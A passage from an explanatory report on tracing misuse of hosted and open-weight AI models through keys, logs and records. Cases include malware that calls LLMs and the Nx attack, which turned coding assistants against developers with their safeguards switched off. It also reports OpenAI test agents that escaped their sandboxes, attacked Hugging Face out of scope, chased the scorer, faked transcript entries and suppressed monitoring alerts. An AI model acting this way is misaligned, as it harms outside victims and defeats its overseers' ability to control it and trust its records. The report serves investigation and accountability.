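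Microsoft probably also used the logs to estimate the scale of the abuse. It alleges thousands of harmful images and at least 2,500 acts of circumvention. At the statutory rate of $200 to $2,500 per act, 2,500 acts come to between $500,000 and $6.25 million. Microsoft could support this figure without knowing who sent the requests, but it would have to identify someone liable to collect the money.

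### The outcome so far

Microsoft has not reported a judgment against any of the defendants. *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, Microsoft's list of its cases through June 2026, describes the seizure of domains in this case but mentions no judgment, settlement or arrest. The list reports prison sentences in an Egyptian phishing case and arrests in a Nigerian one, so Microsoft would probably have mentioned similar results here.

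Law360's title for the case now mentions only Does 4 to 10. This could mean that the named defendants are no longer in the case, or the title may just be shortened. Microsoft said in May 2025 that it was referring other people in the United States and abroad for criminal charges, and prosecutors may be working on cases they haven't made public.

A judgment might not settle whether Microsoft named the right people. If a defendant in Iran or Vietnam never responds, an American court can enter a default judgment, generally accepting the plaintiff's factual allegations about liability as true. Microsoft could therefore win without anyone having challenged the link between an alias and a name.

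### How leaked keys change the weight of a match

A matching API key alone doesn't show whether the account holder or a thief used it, so the odds that it was a thief depend on how common key theft is among accounts used to do harm. That rate can be very different from the rate among all accounts.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a provider has a million working keys and that 1% of them have leaked. Thieves use one in ten of the leaked keys to make prohibited images, which gives 1,000 accounts. One in 10,000 account holders makes such images without any theft, which gives about 100 more. The share of offending accounts whose holder is a victim is then

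$$\frac{1{,}000}{1{,}000 + 100} \approx 0.91$$

So even though 99% of the keys are safe, a provider that always blamed the account holder for misuse of a key would be wrong about ten times out of eleven. If thieves used only one in a hundred leaked keys, 100 account holders would be victims and 100 would be guilty, and the provider would be wrong half the time.

A count of leaked keys is therefore only a starting point. A scan of public code finds strings that look like keys, but some will be duplicates or examples, and the owners will have cancelled others. It also misses keys stolen from private systems. To judge a match, a provider needs to know how many leaked keys still worked and how often strangers used them for the kind of harm in question. Microsoft could estimate both from its past investigations, but it published no such figures with the case.

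A provider can often learn more about a particular key. If a copy appeared in public code on Monday and the strange requests began on Tuesday, theft is much more likely than if no copy had ever appeared. A leak in August can't explain requests from July. Even an earlier leak doesn't clear the account holder, because a guilty one could use it as a believable excuse.

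## Malware that carries API keys or uses the victim's own AI tools

With some malware, investigators start with an API key, whereas Microsoft started with a log and had to find out who had copied its customers' keys. If a program that calls a hosted model contains its API key, anyone with a copy of the file can extract the key and ask the provider whose account it belongs to. Because the key is inside the harmful program, nobody has to search the provider's log for a matching session.

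Other malware needs no key, because it uses an AI assistant that the victim has already installed and logged in to. The provider's records then lead to the victim.

### Searching files for keys

In 2025, SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, looked for malware that carries API keys. *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild*, by Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro, describes a search of a year's files on VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files for scanning. Each provider's keys have a recognisable format, so the researchers could search for keys without knowing any in advance. They found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys.

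An API key in a file was weak evidence of malware. Most of the files researchers found with keys were harmless leaks, according to Paganini (2025) in *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*. Cyber Security News' *LLM-enabled MalTerminal Malware GPT-4* reports that the researchers then focused on files with several keys, since malware may carry spares. They also searched programs for stored prompts and had a language model score each one for malicious intent.

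This led them to MalTerminal, a Windows program that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to write ransomware or code that gives an attacker remote control. The Hacker News (2025) reports no evidence that anyone used it in an attack, and it may have been a demonstration or a tool for security testers. If so, its API key might lead to a security company doing legitimate work.

The format of a key also shows which provider to ask, whereas the owner of the overloaded shop had to guess. If two pieces of malware contain the same key, they probably have the same author, or authors who got the key from the same place. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes PromptFlux, an experimental program that uses Google's Gemini model to rewrite its code, probably to avoid antivirus software. One variant was designed to rewrite itself completely every hour and copy the same API key into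 each new version. The key could therefore link versions that otherwise shared little code.

Requests made with an API key embedded in malware are better evidence about the malware's author if they date from before the file was first uploaded, because anyone who downloads the file can copy the key.

### LameHug's 270 keys

On 10 July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, identified an email campaign targeting government bodies. The emails appeared to come from a ministry official and had an attachment containing LameHug, malware that uses a hosted model to write commands for collecting documents and system information, runs them, and sends the results to the attackers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands*, the model is Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, which LameHug accessed through Hugging Face.

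Cato Networks (2025) estimates that the attackers used about 270 Hugging Face API keys, which Hugging Face calls tokens. Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks the keys were probably stolen but does not give its reasons. If Google is right, Hugging Face could give investigators the names of up to 270 account holders, all of them victims of theft.

Hugging Face could test this by comparing the accounts. Stolen keys should mostly belong to accounts with an ordinary history, while accounts the attackers opened might have similar creation dates and no other activity. If the holders had all exposed their keys in the same place, investigators could also look for the thief there.

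Security Affairs' *LameHug* reports that the attackers sent the emails from a compromised account and used compromised websites for hosting, so the email and hosting records would also lead first to victims.

CERT-UA linked the campaign with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments identify with the GRU, the agency whose officers were charged over the 2016 leaks. Mishcon de Reya's *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025) points out that CERT-UA gave no reasons. Google names the same group and says it identified the activity in June, before CERT-UA found the emails, so it may have its own evidence, but it hasn't published any. MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack methods, introduces the malware as attributed to APT28 without mentioning CERT-UA's moderate confidence. Someone who read only that description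 might think the link was firmer than CERT-UA judged it to be.

The attribution is also only to an organisation, APT28. None of these accounts identifies the person who wrote LameHug or sent the emails, and none cites the keys as grounds for blaming APT28.

### What providers did with the keys

Providers can look up keys that outside researchers can only extract. Google and OpenAI have each acted against malware that used their services.

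| Malware | Provider | What is public about its key | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptFlux | Google | The program contains it | Google disabled the associated assets; it links the malware to no known group |
| HonestCue | Google | Nothing about the key's owner | Google suspects one person or a small group |
| PromptSpy | Google | The attackers can replace it remotely | Google disabled the associated assets |
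| SesameOp | OpenAI | The program contains it | OpenAI disabled a key and an account |

None of these reports shows that investigators identified anyone by looking up an API key. The companies may know more than they published, or may have passed names to the police.

HonestCue calls Gemini, so Google could examine the requests itself. Surprisingly, the February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) instead cites a single VirusTotal submitter, small changes from one sample to the next, and the use of the chat service Discord for testing. This evidence suggests a small operation with limited technical skill, but it isn't enough to identify anyone. The report also describes a black market in hijacked AI keys, so HonestCue's key may have belonged to someone else, though Google doesn't say whether it did.

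Malware of this kind calls the model from the infected machine, so the provider's log contains the victim's network address rather than the attacker's. That address is useful for warning the victim, but the log helps identify the malware's author only if it also includes requests from the author's own machine, perhaps from early tests.

Microsoft's incident responders found the SesameOp malware in July 2025. According to Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025), intruders had been inside the affected network for months. The malware used storage in an OpenAI account to collect encrypted commands and leave encrypted results, without prompting a model. The attackers must also have connected to that storage to leave the commands and collect the results, so OpenAI's log may have contained their connections as well as those of the infected machines. That would have given OpenAI a better chance of identifying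 them.

The account could also show which machines the malware had infected, because the malware created a store named after each one. Investigators with a copy of the malware had the key to decrypt its commands, although the malware deleted each command after fetching it. They would need another key to read the results, and the attackers presumably kept that key.

OpenAI found that the account had made only limited API calls and had not used any models. Its bill was probably tiny, so an alert for unusual spending would have been unlikely to catch it. Microsoft doesn't say who registered the account, who paid for it, or whether the attackers had stolen it.

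When a provider disables a key, every copy of the malware that depends on it immediately loses access. The provider also stops logging new requests that might have revealed more victims or the attacker. It could leave the key active for a while to gather more evidence, but the malware would keep working too, and leaving people exposed for long is hard to justify.

The May edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that PromptSpy, malware that attacks Android phones, starts with built-in credentials but can receive new Gemini keys from the attackers' server. This makes a key less useful for stopping or tracing the malware, since the key on one phone may be only one of several that the malware has used. If the same phones send the same prompts under a new key, Google can connect the two accounts, but it still has to find out who controls them.

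*First Android malware discovered to use Google Gemini* mentions leads that don't depend on Google's logs, including the control server's fixed network address and a website that offered the malware as an update to an app called MorganArg. Whoever rented the server or registered the website left a customer record with a company other than Google.

Investigators rarely encountered malware of this kind in early 2025. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), by Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined 405 malware samples with some connection to AI and found only 12 on customers' machines. Some only used AI branding or may have had AI-written code, and Unit 42 doesn't describe any of the 12 as calling a model while running. But its data from customers' machines ends in June 2025, so it can't show how common such malware has become since.

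### The Nx compromise

Nx, a free tool for building software, gets about 4 million downloads a week, according to JFrog's *Nx Supply Chain Attack Targets AI Tool Users* (2025). In August 2025, an attacker stole the credential for publishing Nx and released 19 malicious versions of it and related packages, according to *nx build*. The first appeared at about 10:32 pm UTC on 26 August, and the malicious versions stayed available for just over five hours (Kurmi, 2025).

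Installing one of the malicious Nx packages automatically ran a script that searched the machine for passwords, access credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. Snyk's *Weaponizing AI coding agents for malware in the Nx malicious package* reports that the script also tried to use three AI coding assistants, Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and Amazon's Q, to find sensitive files with their usual safeguards switched off.

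Suppose the script found Claude Code on a developer's laptop. Anthropic would receive a request to search for passwords, sent from the developer's usual address and software under the developer's account. Any charge would go to the developer. These details could all be correct and still point to the developer, who had only installed a software update.

As in the earlier example of a thief on the holder's own machine, these matches can't distinguish the developer's actions from the script's. Showing that the developer was at the keyboard doesn't help either, since people are often at the keyboard when they install software.

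When an AI assistant refuses a request from malware, the refusal may make the developer look worse. *The s1ngularity npm Attack* (2025) relays figures from the security company Wiz, which found an AI assistant on about half of the compromised systems. Fewer than a quarter of the attempts to steal data through AI succeeded, because the assistants' safeguards rejected suspicious requests. But a refused request can still leave an entry in the provider's log that makes it look as if the developer asked for help with a theft.

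Other companies' records were misleading in the same way. The attacker had published the malicious versions with Nx's credential, so the registry's publishing record would point to the Nx project. According to *s1ngularity*, the script then posted the stolen data in public repositories under each victim's GitHub account. GitHub's records would show developers publishing their own passwords.

A provider could notice the attack by comparing accounts, because hundreds of unrelated developers are unlikely to have asked for nearly the same password search within five hours. The provider could then search its log for the malicious prompt, but it would need to search for every version because the attacker revised the wording. This would find victims, but it would find the attacker only if they had tried the prompt on a traceable account.

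The attacker's own requests to GitHub may be a better lead. In a second wave, someone used stolen credentials to make victims' private repositories public. Those requests probably did not come from the victims' machines, so GitHub may have logged the attacker's IP address or a proxy's.

### What the developer's machine can show

To clear the developer, an investigator needs to know what launched the assistant. Security software on company machines often records what launched each program. A record showing that the Nx installation script launched Claude Code would be much better evidence than anything in Anthropic's log. Many personal laptops have no such record.

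A list of programs that contacted the provider is less useful when malware uses the victim's own AI tools. Microsoft published a search that companies can run on their security records to count connections to OpenAI by program. In the SesameOp case, this search could reveal a programming utility with no obvious reason to contact OpenAI. After the Nx compromise, the equivalent search for Anthropic would show Claude Code contacting Anthropic, as it normally does.

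Installation records can show which version of Nx the developer received and when. An investigator can compare these with the public registry's release times, which the developer cannot alter. The script added a shutdown command to the files that run when a user opens a terminal. If those files contain the command, the script was probably run, not just downloaded.

A developer may honestly deny having installed Nx, because some versions of Nx Console, an add-on for a popular code editor, fetched the latest version of Nx automatically. In that case, the machine's records should show that the add-on started the download.

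The assistant's transcript, if it keeps one, could show the exact instruction and when it was sent. It might also label the instruction as the user's, much as OpenClaw's transcripts do with orders from one agent to another. That label alone should not count against the developer. If the instruction matches the text in the malicious script and appears seconds after the installation, the script almost certainly sent it. PromptFlux left a similar record on the infected machine, a file of Gemini's replies that investigators could compare with Google's log.

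These records can also show that someone is falsely blaming the compromise. It cannot explain requests made before it happened, just as a leaked key cannot explain requests made before the leak. It also cannot explain an instruction to attack another company, because the script searched the developer's own machine. Requests made after the five-hour window are weaker evidence of a false excuse, since a saved copy could still run after the registry had removed the original.

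Because the owner can edit most of these files, an investigator should look for supporting records held by other companies, such as the repository's creation time on GitHub. Evidence may also be lost innocently during clean-up. Snyk sensibly told affected users to replace their credentials at once and follow its clean-up steps, but a developer who removes the package and the shutdown command without first copying the disk may destroy the best evidence that someone else sent the request.

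## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In the Nx compromise, a provider's records could lead investigators to an innocent developer. When agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, there was no customer record to trace because OpenAI, the provider, was running the agents itself. Even so, OpenAI didn't realise that its agents were responsible until nine days after they got in. Chocron and colleagues use the case to motivate their tracing protocol.

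OpenAI explains in an August 2026 technical report that it was running ExploitGym, an 898-task test of whether an agent can turn a software flaw into a working attack. It kept the agents in sandboxes, isolated environments that were supposed to have no internet access, but let them install software from an internal package server. The agents found flaws in that server and used it to reach the internet, where some of them targeted Hugging Face to get material that would help them pass the test. An unreleased research model did most of this, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards also took part.

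### From the intrusion to the announcement

| July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 | Agents enter its production systems over a weekend | Runs the test without noticing the attack |
| 16 | Discloses the intrusion without knowing the model or the operator | Learns of the intrusion |
| 17 | Hears from OpenAI as a customer | Asks whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 | | Gets an alert about its package server, traces it to ExploitGym and starts stopping the test |
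| 20 | Confirms that its evidence overlaps with OpenAI's | Finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and reports them |
| 21 | | Announces that its models were behind the intrusion |

Hugging Face reported more than 17,000 logged events in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) but could not say which model had produced them. It suggested either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model. It did not mention the possibility that a developer was testing its own model with the safeguards switched off.

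Much of Hugging Face's evidence came from outside its own systems. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents had been working from a sandbox hosted at another company. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that sandbox and matched them with its own. It could then see in great detail what the agents had done, but it still could not tell whose agents they were.

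Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the requests contained real attack commands. It used an open-weight model on its own machines instead. A provider that later searched its log for the attackers' commands could have found them in Hugging Face's blocked requests and mistaken the victim for the attacker.

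OpenAI dates its first contact with Hugging Face to 17 July, but *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists it under 16 July, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. Either way, the two companies were discussing the intrusion at least three days before they realised that OpenAI had caused it.

The alert on 19 July came from a separate episode, in which agents were breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure. Some of them ran on a different unreleased model, and OpenAI says their actions played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If they had not broken into OpenAI's servers that day, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find the connection.

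### The evidence that connected the two investigations

OpenAI's responders found that the agents had been storing files in an account at an outside storage platform, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. On 20 July the responders found Hugging Face credentials among those files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them in response to the intrusion, and that its own investigation had turned up the same storage account and the hostname of OpenAI's package server.

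The replaced credentials were fairly weak evidence by themselves, because Hugging Face had also begun replacing credentials as a precaution and might have replaced these two without knowing that anyone had taken them. OpenAI believes Hugging Face knew an attacker had stolen them, but even so it concludes only that the companies might have been investigating the same incident.

The storage account was better evidence. Its credential had leaked publicly, so an unrelated attacker could have used it. But then two attackers would have had to choose the same account within the same few days, one to attack OpenAI's servers and the other to attack Hugging Face.

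The hostname was probably the strongest of the three, because few outsiders would know the name of an internal OpenAI server or have any reason to use it. Somebody who wanted to frame OpenAI could have planted it, since a hostname is only text, but that would not explain how Hugging Face's credentials got into files that OpenAI's own agents had stored. OpenAI doesn't say when Hugging Face found the hostname, or whether anyone there could have recognised it as OpenAI's before 20 July.

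The companies' first public accounts did not obviously describe the same attack. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, OpenAI described stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset. OpenAI's August report includes all three, so the companies had apparently first described different parts of one operation.

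The published times also don't quite match. Hugging Face's reconstruction starts at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, but OpenAI says its agents first ran a command successfully on the outside sandbox at 08:30 that morning. The earlier entries may be failed attempts by the agents, or they may have come from somebody else, since the sandbox was open to anyone. The companies could check by comparing their full logs.

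### Why customer billing could not help

The agents were running in an internal test and no customer had paid for the usage, so tracing the sessions to a payer would have led to OpenAI. Only a small number of OpenAI employees could use the research model. OpenAI may track internal usage for its budgets, but such a record would at best identify the team that started the test.

OpenAI's internal credentials also distinguished poorly between agents. Many research workloads shared one credential for the package server, which created the same problem as a team sharing an API key. OpenAI removed that credential from new workloads in early July, after agents had misused it. According to Willison, the agents then found a way to exchange messages through the server without logging in. They signed many of those messages with made-up names, such as PHASEONE10841.

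Other companies' records did identify people, but not the operator.

| Record | Whom it identifies | Connection to the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's log of the user accounts involved | Users whose access tokens had leaked, including 14 tokens in one public dataset | Agents found the tokens |
| Organization 1's customer file | The owner of the storage account | Agents found the credential in an archive of leaked text |
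| Customer file at Modal, a cloud company | The customer who rented the outside sandbox | The customer had left it open to the internet |
| Hugging Face's record of changes to its private code | Hugging Face itself | Agents had stolen one of its keys |

An investigator who followed only these accounts would most likely have blamed Modal's customer. The agents sent commands from that customer's sandbox for days and connected it to Hugging Face's private network. The sandbox hosted CyberGym, another test of hacking ability, and Hugging Face thought the attackers' software was built on a security-research tool. The five customer datasets the attackers opened also appeared to contain challenges and solutions from this kind of test. Modal's customer would therefore have seemed to have the skill, the equipment and a motive. Modal's billing record might well have confirmed the customer's real name,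 and perhaps shown a rise in usage during the attack.

That conclusion would have been wrong. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters that the customer had published an endpoint that let anyone on the internet run code in its sandboxes (quoted in Willison, 2026). Modal's records of incoming connections might have led back towards OpenAI. But the agents relayed some traffic through public web services, so some of those connections would have led to companies uninvolved in the attack.

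The owners of the leaked tokens would have been less convincing suspects than the owner of the storage account. One person is unlikely to control 14 unrelated accounts, and an investigator who found all 14 tokens in one public dataset would have a simpler explanation, which is that someone took them from there. There was only one storage account, and anyone who looked only at that account would see stolen credentials and attack tools in one person's storage. They would have to find the old leak to learn that a stranger could have put them there.

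The agents used Hugging Face's own key to change a private code repository and propose the change for review, much as an employee might. This could have led investigators to suspect an insider. Hugging Face would have needed its other logs to show that the key had been stolen.

### How far the agents' transcripts can be trusted

Once OpenAI knew where to look, its transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning were better evidence than any account record could provide. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 of these transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board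 on the package server and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

Hugging Face thought the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded from the transcripts that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automated scorer worked. The agents already had a way to produce the answers, but they believed the scorer would disqualify them for getting the answers improperly. Hugging Face could hardly have distinguished these motives by looking at the files the agents opened.

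That belief also led the agents to tamper with the transcripts. They expected the scorer to read them, though OpenAI's scorer did not, and looked for ways to hide what they had done. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had made some entries show a different command from the one that ran. All the tampering the researchers saw was small in scale.

OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both findings could be correct if OpenAI keeps another log that the agents could not alter, but Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. Despite the tampering, there is little doubt that the agents were OpenAI's, because two companies independently found evidence of this. But the tampering makes it harder to establish exactly what a particular agent did. A command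 that appears in both a transcript and Hugging Face's logs is more reliable evidence than one that appears only in the transcript.

Monitoring records may also have gaps. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If an agent can suppress alerts, a lack of alerts doesn't show that it behaved properly.

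Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though they accepted free model access they valued at about $400,000. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read the material. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. The researchers say that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

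### Responsibility when nobody gave the order

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July established who the operator was, but left open what OpenAI was responsible for, because nobody there had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside the scope of their tasks. In Gruber and Hilgert's classification, most of these actions would count as initiated by the agent, although OpenAI had given the agents hacking tasks and removed safeguards that might have stopped them.

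Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before anyone knew who was behind it. It contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compares the case to the Morris worm, an experiment that spread across the early internet in 1988 and led to a conviction under the same law.

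One weakness of the comparison is that Robert Morris, the student who wrote the worm, deliberately released a program designed to enter other people's computers. The Act's main offences require intentional or knowing access, and the published evidence suggests that OpenAI's staff meant the agents to attack only the test's own targets. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said that the company strongly believed there was "no malicious intent", according to The Record.

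A civil claim does not always require intent. AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that it did not cause the harm, that the harm was not foreseeable, or that somebody else was partly at fault. If Hugging Face sued, OpenAI could not escape liability just by showing that the agents had acted without orders. Hugging Face would still have to show that OpenAI had breached a legal duty, such as a duty to take reasonable care.

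Evidence about foreseeability would come mainly from OpenAI's own alerts and decisions. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert that responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop it. On 5 July, after the package server had failed, responders found that somebody or something had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI fixed the flaw it knew about and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The next day, the agents reached the internet again through another route.

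OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the agents' messages at the time. It attributes the attack to a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew other agents in. It also concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. A court would have to decide whether a careful company would have stopped the tests in June or early July. A provider log could show that the agents were misbehaving by then, but staff messages and incident records would be better evidence of who knew and who let the tests continue.

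### The states' demands and California's lawsuit

In early August, fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, telling the company to keep all materials relating to the intrusion, "including the use of any other accounts or services", according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials related to Hugging Face* (2026). That wording would cover the evidence needed to clear the owners of the leaked tokens, the storage account and the sandbox. Stan's *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the states also wanted any notes the agent had left for future versions of itself.

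The coalition, led by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), also demanded that OpenAI not punish whistleblowers and that it stop the tests that had led to the hacking until it could show that it could run them safely. Protecting whistleblowers could matter as much as preserving logs, because employees may know why a manager dismissed an alert even if nobody wrote the reason down.

The demand to preserve records came after much of the clean-up. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages. OpenAI also rebuilt compromised machines. Such steps are necessary but can destroy evidence, as with the Nx clean-up. OpenAI says it preserved the files in the outside storage account before removing them. According to Willison, OpenAI deleted the agents' messages after the package server failed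 in early July, but OpenAI says in its report that it preserved the server's storage. It may have kept a copy and deleted the originals.

Alabama Attorney General Steve Marshall announced a subpoena to OpenAI on 24 August over its "complete lack of oversight" of the agents (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California announced its own investigation in September and served a subpoena on 30 September, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

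California sued the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 unnamed parties on 16 November. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about its safeguards. He wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices, make it give up related profits and impose a penalty of $2,500 on each defendant for each violation.

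Bonta writes that OpenAI claims it learned it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. But according to OpenAI's report, its own monitoring had already uncovered an attack on its servers, and Hugging Face's reply revealed that agents had also attacked an outside company. The difference could matter in court because a company that found the problem itself can more easily argue that its monitoring worked, if late, than one that heard about it from the victim.

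The lawsuit is also a dispute over access to records. Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (YAC News, 2026) reports that OpenAI answered one subpoena with a 14-page letter and no documents. The state also alleges that OpenAI withheld details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company" (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026).

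OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and said it would keep working constructively with the attorney general's office. OpenAI has been unusually open about this one attack, providing a table of events timed to the minute, but Bonta's complaint about missing records also concerns the other incidents.

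According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Some of the others may never have affected anyone outside the company. But Bonta alleges that OpenAI's agents also attacked code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases containing health information. A victim of such an attack might find only a leaked token or somebody else's open sandbox in its logs. It would have no OpenAI customer to trace, and might not learn who was responsible unless OpenAI recognised its own agents and said so.

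## Agents that run on open-weight models without a provider

Hugging Face's early guess that its attackers might be using an open-weight model was wrong. If an outsider had been running one, there might have been no provider to recognise the agents as its own, because anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it without the developer's servers. Which records survive then depends on whose machine the model runs on.

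| Where the model runs | Record of requests to the model | Who has customer details | Whom the records point to |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's own hardware | Only on the operator's machine | Perhaps the shop that sold the hardware | Nobody, until an investigator finds the machine |
| Rented processors | On the rented machine | The rental company | Whoever rented the machine |
| A company that hosts open-weight models | Ordinary provider log | The hosting company | The account holder |
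| A stranger's exposed server | Perhaps the server's own log | The stranger's internet or cloud company | The stranger, and perhaps an address the operator used |

An operator who owns the hardware needs no API key and gets no bill for usage. The website that supplied the model may have logged the download, but popular models have so many users that a download is weak evidence against any one of them. The victim's log still contains the address the agent connected from, and the operator's machine may hold full transcripts, like those Gruber and Hilgert recovered from OpenClaw.

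A company that rents out processors has records of the customer and the payment, though the customer may have evaded its identity checks. It doesn't normally see the prompts, because the customer installs and runs the model. Its records can show that a particular machine was running during an attack, but thousands of others were running at the same time. An investigator needs further evidence to identify the right one, such as an IP address in the victim's log.

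Many companies, often including the model's developer, sell access to open-weight models through API keys. Unit 42 describes a hacker whose agent ran on DeepSeek's model in May 2026. The agent accidentally exposed the hacker's whole working directory to the internet, including session logs and API keys. The hacker called DeepSeek's service directly, so DeepSeek presumably had an account for those sessions. But Unit 42 cites the hacker's GitHub activity, not anything from DeepSeek, and identifies the hacker only by two aliases and a city, Zhuhai.

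The same hacker had also tried American models through a proxy. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked some requests and that it had already disabled an account it believes was connected to the campaign. An operator who settles on an open-weight model may therefore have left records with a provider that blocked some of their requests.

### Model servers left open to strangers

Some owners leave a model server open to the internet, so a stranger's agent can use it without an account. *Silent Brothers*, a joint project of SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, looked for exposed servers running Ollama, a free program for running models on one's own machine. Ollama accepts requests only from that machine unless the owner changes a setting. Over 293 days, the scans recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 servers in 130 countries.

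Far fewer servers were available at any one time. The scans detected 36% of the servers only once, while the 13% detected more than 100 times accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. SentinelLABS describes a persistent core of about 23,000. A home server may also appear in the total more than once if its network address changes. A separate survey, Censys' *Ollama Drama*, found about 10,600 exposed servers.

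The scans show that strangers could have used these servers, but not how many did. More than 48% of the servers advertised tool calling. SentinelLABS treats this as an ability to run code and reach other systems, but the software that carries out the tool calls may be on the caller's machine rather than the server. The figure is better evidence of how many servers could supply the model for somebody else's agent.

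SentinelLABS says strangers can use the persistent servers without authentication, usage monitoring or billing controls. The server's software may still log each caller's address, which could lead to the agent's operator or only to a proxy. The server's owner pays for the extra electricity, but the bill doesn't distinguish a stranger's use from the owner's. An investigator who traces an agent's model to such a server will therefore find the server's owner first, and the owner may not know that anyone else was using it. SentinelLABS also warns that attackers could send harmful traffic through these machines so that it appears to come from an ordinary household.

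The scans could not classify the type of network for 16% to 19% of the servers, depending on the method. SentinelLABS calls nearly a fifth of the infrastructure anonymous, which probably overstates the problem, because an internet company could still know which customer was using an address that the scans couldn't classify. An investigator would have to get that information from the company.

Criminals also sell access to exposed servers. Cohen and Fogel's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (2026) reports that honeypots (decoy servers) run by their company, Pillar Security, recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, or about 972 a day. It connects some of this activity to a marketplace that advertised models from more than 30 providers and sold unauthorised access at discounts of 40% to 60%.

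A honeypot has no legitimate users, so almost any session is suspicious. But many sessions may only have tested whether the server worked, and by late January, 60% of the attack traffic came from what Cohen and Fogel consider a separate campaign. The 35,000 sessions therefore show neither the size of the marketplace nor how many real servers its customers used. Pillar also sells protection against such attacks, which gives it an interest in making them look common.

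Cohen and Fogel trace the marketplace to someone using the alias "Hecker", mainly because that name appeared in the greeting on its administration page. They also found technical records that the marketplace had in common with another online service. This evidence could connect the two businesses, but it doesn't include their owner's legal name. The marketplace accepted PayPal as well as cryptocurrency, so PayPal may have customer details for the seller and some buyers. To identify a buyer whose agent did harm, an investigator would have to trace the exposed server to the marketplace, and then to one of the marketplace's customers.

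### The BOSSAI attacks in Taiwan

*BOSSAI* (November 2026), by the research unit of the security company Acronis, describes a lone attacker in Taiwan who aimed a system of 12 AI agents at hundreds of organisations in eleven countries. Commercial models helped build the system, but they resisted every request to find or exploit a weakness, and several responded with requests for proof that the work was legal. The attacker therefore ran the attacking agents almost entirely on "abliterated" local models, which somebody had modified so that they no longer refused.

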